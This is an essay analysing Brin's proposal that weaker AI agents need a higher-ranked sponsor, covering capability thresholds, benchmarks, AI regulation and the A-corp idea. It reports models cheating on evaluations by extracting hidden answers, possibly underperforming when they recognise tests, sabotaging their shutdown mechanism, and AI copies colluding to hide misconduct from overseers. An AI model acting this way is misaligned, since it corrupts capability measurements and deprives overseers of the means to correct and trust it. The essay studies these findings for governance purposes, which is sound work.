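# Requiring AI agents to have a higher-ranked sponsor who answers for them

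## The proposal and what it leaves undecided

A sponsor rule for AI agents requires that someone of higher standing answer for an agent before others do business with it. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, spending money or running code, with little step-by-step direction. Its sponsor is the person, organisation or AI system that vouches for it and answers for what it does. David Brin, a science-fiction writer with a doctorate in physics, proposed the rule in 2023 as a small part of a scheme for holding AI systems to account. No one has built that scheme as he stated it.

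A dental practice, for example, might leave its reordering to an agent, which tries to order forty boxes of gloves from an online wholesaler. Before selling anything, the wholesaler asks who answers for the agent. The agent presents a voucher, a checkable record in which an insurer accepts responsibility for the agent's orders, up to a stated sum and until a stated date. The wholesaler confirms with the insurer that the voucher is genuine and ships the gloves. It would not sell them without a voucher. If the agent orders four thousand boxes by mistake and the practice refuses to take them, the wholesaler can turn to the insurer, a named party with an address and money. Brin asked only that a higher-ranked entity vouch for the agent and that others be able to find that entity. He did not specify the other details in this example.

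### From rivalry to vouching

The rule comes from *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an essay Brin wrote for WIRED in mid-2023. He first argues from history that moral codes imposed from above never restrained the powerful, who found ways around them. In his account, accountability to rivals did restrain them, though imperfectly. Societies broke up concentrated power and had people of similar strength compete under rules, in arenas such as markets, courts, science and elections. For example, a lawyer catches another lawyer's tricks because she knows them too.

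Brin wants AI systems to report each other's cheating and lying. He argues that humans will soon be too slow to notice when an advanced system does either. A comparable system could notice, and could earn memory, processing power or access to physical resources for reporting it. Regulators would not have to define every offence in advance, and the arrangement might keep working after the systems became too advanced for humans to supervise.

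That is a large inference from human history, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel challenged Brin on it on the Mindplex podcast in 2024. Goertzel argued that ten thousand AI systems could merge into one mind, which ten thousand people cannot do, so mutual accountability would last only as long as most of the systems wanted it to. He still thought it very important for the first years of human-level AI, when groups of humans with their own interests will back each system. Brin conceded that mutual accountability might not work, but said that nothing else had ever worked among people.

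Brin thinks the main obstacle to rivalry among AI systems is the lack of distinct rivals. He complains that most people who write about AI picture a few companies and governments that each own an obedient system, software that copies itself everywhere without limit, or a single machine overlord. None of these pictures includes separate parties who could accuse one another. He therefore proposes that each of the stronger systems be a distinct individual, with a registered name and an address in the physical world, so that others can establish which one did what. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a more conventional paper from Google DeepMind, has since made the similar suggestion of creating an "individual" that others can sanction, so that AI systems can take part in contracts.

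Brin first considers how Guy Huntington, an identity and authentication consultant, would register agents. Huntington's case study is "MedBot", a diagnostic system that needs patient data, performs functions that may change within seconds, and must leave a trail that people or other systems can examine later. He also considers software that spawns many copies and variants, and ant-like arrangements in which sub-copies work for a larger entity. According to Brin, Huntington assumes that a major institution would run the register and that it could work purely as software. Brin doubts both assumptions because governments move slowly, some countries and companies would opt out for advantage, and someone will eventually forge an identity that consists only of a code.

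Brin's own answer is the soul kernel, a part of the AI system that stays in one specific piece of hardware memory, in a computer whose location others know. The rest of the system can run anywhere. A customer or a rival system can query, or "ping", the kernel to learn whether the process it is dealing with belongs to that AI system. Brin compares the kernel to the driver's licence in a wallet. He would require a kernel only for systems that exceed a certain level of capability and want others to trust them.

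He deals with weaker systems in two sentences. If a system operates below "some arbitrary level of ability", he says we can demand that "some entity who is ranked higher", with a soul kernel of its own, vouch for it. He gives no practical argument for this, but one is that without a rule like this, a strong system could keep its own record clean and cheat through weak agents that had no kernel and no name.

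### Refusal to do business

Brin expects customers to enforce his scheme and declines to design courts or police for it. People, institutions and friendly AI systems would query the kernel and refuse to do business with any system that failed the check. On the podcast he said that systems without identification would trade less and so get fewer of the chips and other resources they need. He thinks refusal can spread faster than parliaments can legislate, and that it can still work if some parties opt out.

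Refusal requires less agreement than a ban. In Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt adapted from his 2026 book, Brin dismisses a moratorium on AI research because the parties will never all accept it. Refusal needs only what he called on Mindplex "a critical mass of people and institutions". But individual businesses still face a free-rider problem. A wholesaler that turns away agents without vouchers loses their orders to a competitor that doesn't check for them, and until most wholesalers refuse, each has a reason to wait for the others.

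Goertzel saw no technical obstacle but thought adoption would be hard, partly because hostile states do not accept each other's identity documents. He pointed to finance, where firms already have to verify their customers or face legal penalties. Because the law enforces those checks, they are better evidence for compulsory checks than for voluntary refusal. In the same conversation, Brin acknowledged that governments have a role in getting the refusals started.

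An entity can lose its kernel through a lawsuit or other legal process, or because the owner of its host computer disowns it. It must then find another host that the public trusts, or offer a plausibly better version of itself. If it does neither, it becomes an outlaw that nobody respectable deals with. Brin does not discuss how much power this gives the computer's owner, who can apparently disown the entity without a court's permission. He also does not say what happens to the weaker agents the entity was vouching for.

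### Sponsor and creator

Brin gives a moral reason for the sponsor rule in a parenthesis: "it is only basic decency for creators to take responsibility for their creations". This reason applies only to creators, but the rule lets any higher-ranked entity with a kernel vouch for an agent, whether or not it helped create the agent. Brin does not address the difference, and writes as though the sponsor were always the creator.

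An agent's creator and its sponsor are often different. A programmer who builds a small agent at home has no soul kernel, so under the rule as written she cannot vouch for it. A large AI system with a kernel and a good reputation could vouch for an agent it first met yesterday. A sponsor also takes on an agent by choice and may later want to withdraw, while the creator's role is permanent.

A working agent also involves other parties, and in the dental practice a different one holds each role. The developer is the laboratory that trained the language model on which the ordering agent runs. The creator is the freelance programmer who built the agent on that model, wrote its instructions and connected it to the wholesaler. The deployer is the purchasing cooperative that put the agent to use for its members and keeps it running. The principal is the dentist, on whose behalf the agent acts. The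 sponsor is the insurer that issued the voucher.

When the agent orders its four thousand boxes, Brin's reason points to the programmer or perhaps the laboratory as sponsor, since both have some claim to have brought the agent into being. The voucher points to the insurer, which can pay but may never have looked at the agent's instructions. The programmer knows the instructions but may have no money. The cooperative watches the agent from day to day and could switch it off. A court might settle on any of them. Whoever writes a sponsor rule has to decide which of these parties may serve as sponsor and which must, and can't settle this by appealing to the duties of creators.

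### What the two sentences leave open

Brin calls the capability threshold, the level of ability below which an agent must have a sponsor, "arbitrary". On Mindplex he again spoke only of AI systems "above a certain level". He names no test and no body to run one, and he does not say how soon a system that has improved must get its own kernel. He also sets no minimum level of ability for the rule to apply, so, read literally, it covers a script that sorts e-mail as well as an agent that spends money.

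Rank could mean ability, reputation, legal standing or simply having a kernel. These do not always go together, since a modest firm may have a longer record of honesty than a very capable system. Ranking also seems at odds with the rest of Brin's argument, in which he wants flat hierarchies and rivals of roughly equal strength. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), a blog post in which he annotates a chatbot's review, Brin proposes that only the topmost AI systems should earn the use of the word "I", and only after they have criticised each other's worthiness. This suggests that rank could come from the judgement of peers, though he does not connect the idea with sponsorship.

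Brin does not specify a penalty for the sponsor. He describes how an entity forfeits its kernel, but not whether it could do so because an agent it vouched for misbehaved. The sponsor might lose its kernel, money, some reputation or the right to vouch again. If it loses nothing, the wholesaler learns little from a voucher, because a sponsor with nothing at stake can give one to any agent that asks.

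Agents also start other agents. In a follow-up to the essay, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), Brin suggests rewarding systems that grow smarter and behave well by letting them reproduce into smaller entities. He admits that some will cheat and perhaps "flood the world with offspring". Smaller entities may well fall below the threshold and need a sponsor. The parent is the obvious candidate, which would make creator and sponsor the same entity. But an agent that needs a sponsor can have offspring too, and Brin does not say whether it may vouch for them or whether only an entity with a kernel can.

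This question matters in practice because a single task can involve many agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on AI and legal incentives, opens with a fictional scene set in 2030, in which a user accepts an assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service that runs on a different model, while a cluster of small open-source agents probes the router. The paper also cites a claim by the makers of Kimi K2.5, an existing model, that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which are agents it starts to do parts of its work. Under a sponsor rule, someone must vouch for each of these agents or explain why vouching once covers them all.

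### Brin's later statements

Since 2023 Brin has focused mostly on the upper tier of the scheme, the strong systems with their own identities. On the podcast he called the core of the idea "pingable ID" and described the idea as very tentative. Prisco, Bainbridge and Meyers (2026), in *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, include a summary of a talk he gave in December 2025, mostly drafted by an AI model. He again urged people to refuse AI systems that cannot show a verified identity and reputation. When the discussion turned to systems that might build a good reputation as cover for a long fraud, Brin conceded the difficulty and said the best countermeasure available was competing AI systems with incentives to expose bad actors. The same worry applies to sponsors, who could vouch honestly for years until vouching dishonestly became profitable enough.

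Brin's book *AiLIEN MINDS* came out in March 2026. In his notes on the chatbot's review, Brin says the book's distinctive contribution is its discussion of how to give AI systems incentives to hold each other accountable, which he thinks can work only through "individuation and selective reproduction". He then posted a second machine-written account, by Anthropic's model Claude, in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds* (2026), and called it accurate. Claude's account highlights distinct identities, mutual accountability and "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courts and peer review for testing AI systems and proposals for governing them. Neither Brin's notes nor Claude's account mentions sponsors for weaker systems.

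In a comment under the second post, a reader recommended a paper on how agents can safely hand tasks to sub-agents. Brin replied that such a structure still needs incentives for accountability, which work only on entities that have individuality. If he is right, rewarding or punishing a short-lived sub-agent with no lasting identity would do little, which is a reason to make some longer-lasting party answer for it.

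In Brin's Uplift novels, which could be read as an older model for the rule, advanced species raise animals to intelligence, and the new species eventually do the same for others. When ChatGPT presented AI as humanity's real-world version of this, Brin wrote that the analogy was flattering but "not very germane". He was answering a general comparison, and sponsorship had not come up, but his remark is still a good reason not to fill the gaps in the essay with rules from the novels.

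He has returned to incentives repeatedly since then. In a post of updates to the book, *AIlien Minds* (2026), he discusses a product that runs Google's Gemini model on a single disconnected server. He argues that such isolation favours whichever systems escape, and asks for "positive incentives toward individuation" instead. By August, in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), he claimed that some AI entities had already begun to escape their developers and roam as "free agents", and asked what might keep them more like dogs than wolves. Such an agent would have no deployer or principal, and possibly no creator willing to come forward. Shops could still refuse to deal with it, but it would need to find a sponsor among parties that had no part in making or using it.

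## Deciding which agents need a sponsor

Brin did not specify the capability threshold. Setting one requires deciding which ability to measure, who runs the test, when to repeat it, and whether to test a model, an agent with its tools, or a group of agents. Any of these decisions can move an agent across the threshold even if the agent hasn't changed.

### Which ability to measure

One possible criterion is the length of the tasks an agent can finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon. A rule might require a sponsor for every agent with a horizon below 24 hours.

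GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code detailing the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of these numbers robust.

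Under the 24-hour threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol would need a sponsor only if cheating counts as failure. Even then, the result is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model avoids the sponsor requirement by cheating. A rule that exempts high scorers should therefore follow METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure. It could also treat frequent cheating as a reason to require a sponsor, whatever the score.

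Which agents need a sponsor also depends on what the test covers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. If agents scoring below 165 needed a sponsor, only Fable would need one based on the overall index, and only Astra would based on the software score.

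Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. This matters less for a threshold than for a forecast, because a threshold only has to sort agents into those above it and those below. But a regulator who adds a safety margin of ten points can't know how much extra ability the margin represents.

Agents may also do better on tests than at work, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand report on METR's November update,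 puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. The tasks differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but with a 24-hour threshold, an agent would not need a sponsor if judged on METR's tasks and would need one if judged on OpenAI's.

### The model or the agent

A model acts through software called a harness, which passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its decisions. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, has measured how much the harness affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's best score as 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

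The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than the model's score at maximum effort in the first.

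ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison of models from different companies, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its own company's features. The adapter score is closer to what a sponsor rule requires, since a wholesaler deals with an agent as it actually runs, including its tools.

Testing every agent as it runs would be expensive. ARC Prize's runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each setting, which is far too much for an agent that reorders dental gloves. A cheaper rule would be to test the model once in several harnesses and assign one of the resulting scores to every agent built on it. Under Brin's rule, the cautious choice is the lowest score, because an agent with a high score doesn't need a sponsor.

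### Who tests, and how often

If agents that score well don't need a sponsor, their developer has a reason to test them with whichever harness gives the highest scores. OpenAI quoted the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Outside testers would help, but they may depend on the developer for access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. It also warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

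Test results soon go out of date. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for an earlier OpenAI model on the same benchmark. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), its successor on 17 November. An annual test could have missed the whole period in which GPT-6 Astra was the newest model. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

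The line also needs review as models improve. Faisal reports that the task length the best models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. If the line stays at 24 hours, most new agents will soon be above it and the rule will cover only old or cheap ones. If the line rises with the best models, an agent that worked without a sponsor last year will need one this year even though it hasn't changed. A fixed line makes sense if some absolute level of ability makes an agent fit to answer for itself, while a moving line makes sense if the worry is that stronger agents will outwit an agent without a sponsor.

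### Duties on the weak and on the strong

Brin's rule requires sponsors for weaker systems, while laws on frontier AI put extra duties on the developers of the most advanced models. These laws identify such models mainly by the computation used in training. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure based on its capabilities or impact.

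California's SB 53 (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher than the European one. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed only the European threshold. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

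The main reason for putting duties on more capable agents is that they can do more harm. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), in an overview of infrastructure for AI agents, mention a cyberattack on Hugging Face that OpenAI agents carried out autonomously, which a script that sorts e-mail could not have done. California's legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies, but they conceded that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

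Brin's direction makes sense if the worry is that nobody will answer for short-lived agents, or that strong systems will cheat by using weak ones. He also constrains the strong systems by requiring each to have a soul kernel.

The weakness in his version is its assumption that ability makes an entity answerable. An agent whose horizon grows from one hour to a hundred has no more money than before and can do far more damage. Releasing it from sponsorship at that point is hard to defend unless its kernel comes with assets or a legally responsible owner.

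Compute has practical advantages over a capability test, because a developer can estimate it before training and the choice of harness doesn't change it. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify. But compute describes the model, and the same model can run both an agent that places orders and an agent that hacks. Compute thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the European threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold, partly to ease the burden on their own firms.

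### Low scores, upgrades and groups

An agent can score below its ability because of how it is tested. GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports about three times that score when the reasoning was kept and older material was condensed. Under Brin's rule, an error like this would lead to an unnecessary sponsor, while under a law that puts duties on high scorers, it would exempt a strong model from those duties.

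An agent might also score low on purpose if its model can recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, though this doesn't show that it fails them deliberately. Brin's rule gives low scorers more supervision, which seems to discourage deliberate failure, but it also spares them from having to keep a kernel and lets them do business using their sponsor's name and money. A system intending fraud, or a developer who wants someone else to carry the risk, might accept the extra supervision to get those advantages.

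Testers have some ways to detect a model that is strategically underperforming. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be doing this. The method requires access to the model's reasoning, which an insurer asked to vouch for a dental practice's agent would not normally have.

Tool upgrades are a different problem, because a deployer can make them without the developer. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its software and 30.16% without it. The claim is unverified, but if it is roughly right, a deployer could lift an agent over an 80% threshold in an afternoon by installing new software. Neither compute count would rise, because the model would not have been trained further.

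Under a simple reading of Brin's rule, the agent would stop needing a sponsor right after a change, before anyone had tested the result. The requirement should therefore last until a new test is complete. The sponsor should also hear about the upgrade at once, because an insurer that agreed to cover an agent able only to reorder gloves faces a different risk when the cooperative gives that agent a web browser and a payment card.

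Testing agents one at a time doesn't measure what a group of them can do. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a hands-on review, describes the model directing sub-agents, including some that run on other models. If someone divided a job among two hundred weak agents, each of which rented a little computing time or sent a few dozen messages, together they might do what one strong agent could. METR's and ARC Prize's scores are for single models, so we can't tell from them how often that would work.

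If each member runs on a small model, the group stays below every compute threshold. Brin's rule does better because it requires a sponsor for each member. But the two hundred vouchers may come from a dozen sponsors, each of whom sees only a few harmless tasks, and then nobody answers for what the group does as a whole. Testing the group as one unit would fix that, but weak agents could then shed their sponsors by working together until their joint score passed the threshold. To prevent this, a group's score should be able to add duties but not remove them.

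SB 53's revenue test adds together the revenue of companies under common control. A sponsor rule could likewise add up the spending or computing power of all agents under one controller and require one sponsor to answer for them all. This depends on finding the controller, and it would not catch agents from separate owners that coordinate with each other.

### Judging the action instead

A rule can avoid most of these measurements by basing the need for a sponsor on what an agent is about to do. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter identity requirements for more consequential actions, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. They compare this with how people show identification to open an account but not to pay in cash. Their proposal concerns identifiers that lead back to a responsible legal person, but the same approach would work for sponsors.

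The dental practice's agent could buy forty boxes of gloves without a sponsor if it paid in advance, because the wholesaler would risk little. It would need a sponsor to ask for sixty days' credit or to order anaesthetics. The wholesaler can judge this from the order, without knowing the agent's test scores. An agent therefore gains nothing by deliberately scoring low, and an upgraded agent needs a sponsor as soon as it tries something more serious.

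Someone still has to list the actions that require a sponsor, and some consequences are hard to foresee. Opening a bank account is easy to list because it is a distinct event at a firm that already checks identities. Sending a message or publishing code is harder to classify because it is usually harmless but occasionally does serious damage, depending partly on the sender's ability. A capable agent may also find a route that is not on the list. Hadfield and colleagues warn that agents shut out of ordinary payment systems may turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer. Groups can also split a large action into small ones that each fall below the limit, so this rule too needs a way to add them up.

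Even so, for most commerce it is better to base the sponsor requirement on the agent's action than on its ability, because the party enforcing the rule can observe the action. Ability is more useful to the sponsor, who can use test results to set a price and decide what the agent may do. There is also a case for requiring a sponsor for everything a very capable agent does, since nobody can list in advance all the harmful things it might do. Such a requirement would reverse the direction of Brin's threshold.

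### Outgrowing the need for a sponsor

Under a rule based on actions, an agent never fully outgrows the need for a sponsor, though it may perform many actions without one. An agent can outgrow that need under a capability threshold, and Brin's scheme implies that it should then have its own kernel. One high score is weak grounds for dropping the requirement, because changing the harness can add 37 points.

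European law has a procedure for leaving a regulated class. Under *Article 52* (also in the European Commission's edition), a developer whose model the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can request reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision. The developer must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission also publishes an up-to-date list of the models in the class.

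A sponsor rule could borrow most of this. The deployer would apply for release, and an independent tester would examine the agent with its current tools by more than one method. The voucher would stay in force until the decision, and a public entry would record the date of release so the wholesaler would know which orders the insurer still covered. The rule could also require a released agent to find a sponsor again only if it fell somewhat below the level for release. Otherwise an agent near that level might gain and lose its sponsor with every software update.

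Releasing an agent from its sponsor would still leave the wholesaler with no one to sue. Hadfield and colleagues discuss legal personhood, which would let agents sue and be sued, as a future possibility. Until the law provides for it, some person or company should have to accept the responsibility that the sponsor gives up, and would in effect become the new sponsor. For now, a very capable agent might no longer need spending limits or approval for each order, but it should still have someone who will pay for mistakes such as the four thousand unwanted boxes of gloves.

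## Deciding who may act as a sponsor

Brin requires a sponsor to rank higher than the agent and to have a soul kernel. Meeting these conditions doesn't show that a sponsor would suit the glove wholesaler. The wholesaler wants a sponsor that can see what the agent is doing, can stop it, has something to lose if the agent goes wrong, and has to answer a court summons, but few parties meet all four requirements.

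### What "higher-ranked" could mean

A sponsor might outrank an agent by being more capable, better resourced or more trusted. Suppose three parties offer to vouch for the dental practice's ordering agent. A leading AI system can check every order within a second, but it owns nothing and has never settled a dispute. A property company has $50 million in the bank, but its staff don't understand agents and it contests every claim against it. A retired bookkeeper has paid every debt on time for thirty years but has only $20,000 in savings. The AI system ranks highest in capability, the property company in resources and the bookkeeper in trust.

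The wholesaler's choice of sponsor should depend on the risk. If the agent orders four thousand boxes on credit, the wholesaler needs the property company's money and may need a lawyer to collect it. If the agent places hundreds of small orders a day, only the AI system can check them all. If it orders anaesthetics, which cost little but are dangerous if misused, the bookkeeper's scruples may matter most.

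Resources, capability and trust all make poor general tests. An agent usually owns nothing, so anyone with a little money would outrank it in resources. A capability test would exclude more people as agents improve. The dentist could no longer sponsor the ordering agent once it became better at purchasing than she is, even though she is easy to find and has money to lose. Trust takes years to build, so requiring it would shut out honest newcomers.

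A rule could set minimum requirements for sponsors, such as enough money to cover the voucher, a way to stop the agent and an address where a court can serve papers. A sponsor that met them would qualify whether or not it outranked the agent.

### A named person

The dentist could sponsor the agent herself. She would learn what it had bought when the parcels or the bill arrived, but she would not see the decisions behind each order. *How to Count AIs* points out that people nominally control every step an agent takes, but most software engineers let it work on its own and intervene only if the result is unsatisfactory. Checking every step would use up the time the agent was supposed to save.

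A clinician who sponsors a purchasing agent can stop it by cancelling its payment card, though it may place forty orders while she treats one patient. If a purchasing cooperative runs the agent, she also has to ask the cooperative to switch it off. She has plenty to lose, including her savings and her licence to practise, and courts have long experience of making people pay. But an individual sponsor may die, move abroad, disappear or have no money left to seize.

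*How to Count AIs* also argues that if a person had no practical way to prevent a harm, making her liable deters nothing and may be unfair. This objection is weaker for a sponsor than for someone who merely used an agent, because the sponsor accepted the risk in advance, up to a stated sum, and could have refused it or charged for it. Her payment also compensates the wholesaler, which has value even if it prevents no future mistakes. A named person is therefore a reasonable sponsor for an agent with a low spending limit, but a poor one for an agent that could cost more than she owns.

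### A company

A company's role determines what it can observe. The cooperative that runs the ordering agent has the agent's logs and can cut off its access within minutes. The insurer sees only what others report and can only withdraw its voucher. If the insurer is the sponsor, it should make the cooperative promise to report unusual behaviour and to stop the agent on request.

A company also outlasts the people who work for it. The law can hold it responsible for an employee's wrongdoing even when nobody can establish which employee was at fault. That would help the wholesaler if twenty sub-agents had contributed to an order and nineteen of them no longer existed.

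However, an employer is not liable for everything an employee does. Courts consider, among other things, how the act relates to the employee's job. If a sponsor could argue that an act fell outside the agent's job, it would avoid paying when the agent behaves most strangely. The voucher should therefore cover whatever the agent does with the credentials the sponsor approved, up to the stated limit.

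Courts can reach a company through its registered address, but the company may have no money to pay a judgment. Many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. Someone could put $100 into such a company and have it vouch for a thousand agents. A sponsor rule should require company sponsors to disclose their owners and to hold assets or insurance in proportion to the agents they vouch for.

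### A more capable AI system

The advantage of an AI sponsor is that, in Brin's words, "the watchers are made of the same stuff as the watched." A capable system could read each order before it reached the wholesaler, compare it with the practice's earlier purchases and block anything unusual. This works only if the agent's orders have to pass through the sponsor, because otherwise the AI sponsor sees no more of them than the insurer does.

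An AI sponsor might lose its kernel, its reputation or some of the computing power it needs to run. But it can't pay for the gloves unless the law lets it own property, and the wholesaler can't sue it.

Similarity to an agent helps an AI sponsor understand it, but may also lead the sponsor to make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 orders and its sponsor reviews every order. If the sponsor's errors are independent of the agent's and it misses 10% of the mistakes, 50 get through. If half of the agent's mistakes instead come from a misunderstanding that the sponsor shares, it misses all 250 of those and 10% of the rest, so 275 get through.

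A second AI reviewer helps much only if its errors differ from those of the other systems. It would reduce the 50 remaining mistakes to five if all three systems' errors were independent, but it would reduce the 275 mistakes only to about 253 if it shared the misunderstanding.

The sponsor's average accuracy on a general test wouldn't reveal this, so a regulator would have to test the sponsor on mistakes that this agent, or others built on the same model, had made. Choosing a sponsor from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the regulator should measure the overlap before relying on that choice. A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement also helps. For example, a fixed limit of a hundred boxes would stop the order for four thousand even if neither system flagged it.

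A sponsor may also share the agent's goal. *How to Count AIs* illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Punishing Anna for Betty's offence deters neither, and Anna may even confess to things that Betty did. If the sponsor were a copy of the agent with the same goal, both might accept the loss of the sponsor's kernel to achieve it. Models with common goals could also hide each other's misconduct from the people overseeing them.

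It isn't clear how much current models care about their copies. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. The article takes this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies. But the instruction also made the shutdown sound more final, which might have led even a model that cared only about itself to resist more.

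Better records of how models behave together would help. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards", which could report how their agents coordinate and how often they try to collude. Until regulators have this evidence, an AI system should not be the only sponsor of its own copies. In general, an AI system makes a better supervisor than guarantor, because it may spot the mistaken order in time but can't pay for it afterwards.

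### A company owned by people and run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the missing money and legal standing through a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". People would own it and AI systems would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

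The A-corp is meant to solve two problems of identity. One is "thin" identity, which means connecting each action by an AI system to a human principal, much as banks must establish who is behind a transaction. This is hard because starting a new copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. Everyone who uses agents also has some reason to keep the agents' actions untraceable, since even an honest user risks liability.

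"Thick" identity means dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that thin identity is not enough because a principal can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does. They compare the agent to an employee who goes on a murderous rampage. In their view, it may be right to hold the employer liable, but it would be perverse if the law could do nothing to the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out.

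Thick identity is difficult because an AI system has no body and no obvious boundary. A model can run in many copies, an agent can change models partway through a job, and systems from several companies can work as one. Some of those systems may share goals while others compete. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib leave open which of them form a single agent, and expect the systems to sort themselves into coherent groups once they depend on a common pool of property.

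#### Keys and tokens

The human owner gives an AI manager a private key, a secret code it uses to sign the A-corp's decisions. The key proves the manager's authority, and whoever holds it can spend the A-corp's money, agree to contracts and settle lawsuits. The manager can also issue tokens that give other AI systems narrower powers, and can withdraw them later. In the article's story of the slow internet connection, one copy of the assistant may look at network settings but not change them, another may investigate outside services but not pay for them, and another may spend up to $100.

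A bank or supplier checks that the agent's token permits the action. It doesn't need to know how many systems are involved or whether today's agent is the same one as yesterday's. The law treats every action under the A-corp's credentials as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp can't claim that a subordinate exceeded its instructions. Under a sponsor rule, the A-corp would count as the sponsor of every agent that holds one of its tokens.

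An A-corp's owners must be identifiable people, and a change of owner takes effect only once it is in a public record. The owners have limited liability, so they can normally lose only what they put in. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib prefer limited liability because it would encourage people to use A-corps. Courts could still pursue the owners personally if they gave the A-corp too little capital, mixed its money with their own, used it to hide a fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. The three would accept wider liability if experience showed it was necessary.

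#### Why a manager would choose its subordinates carefully

The central argument for the A-corp is that AI systems need resources whatever their goals are, above all the computing power they run on. If the A-corp holds those resources, its manager has a reason to protect them. A subordinate with too much power might spend the A-corp's money on its own projects or commit an offence for which the A-corp has to pay damages.

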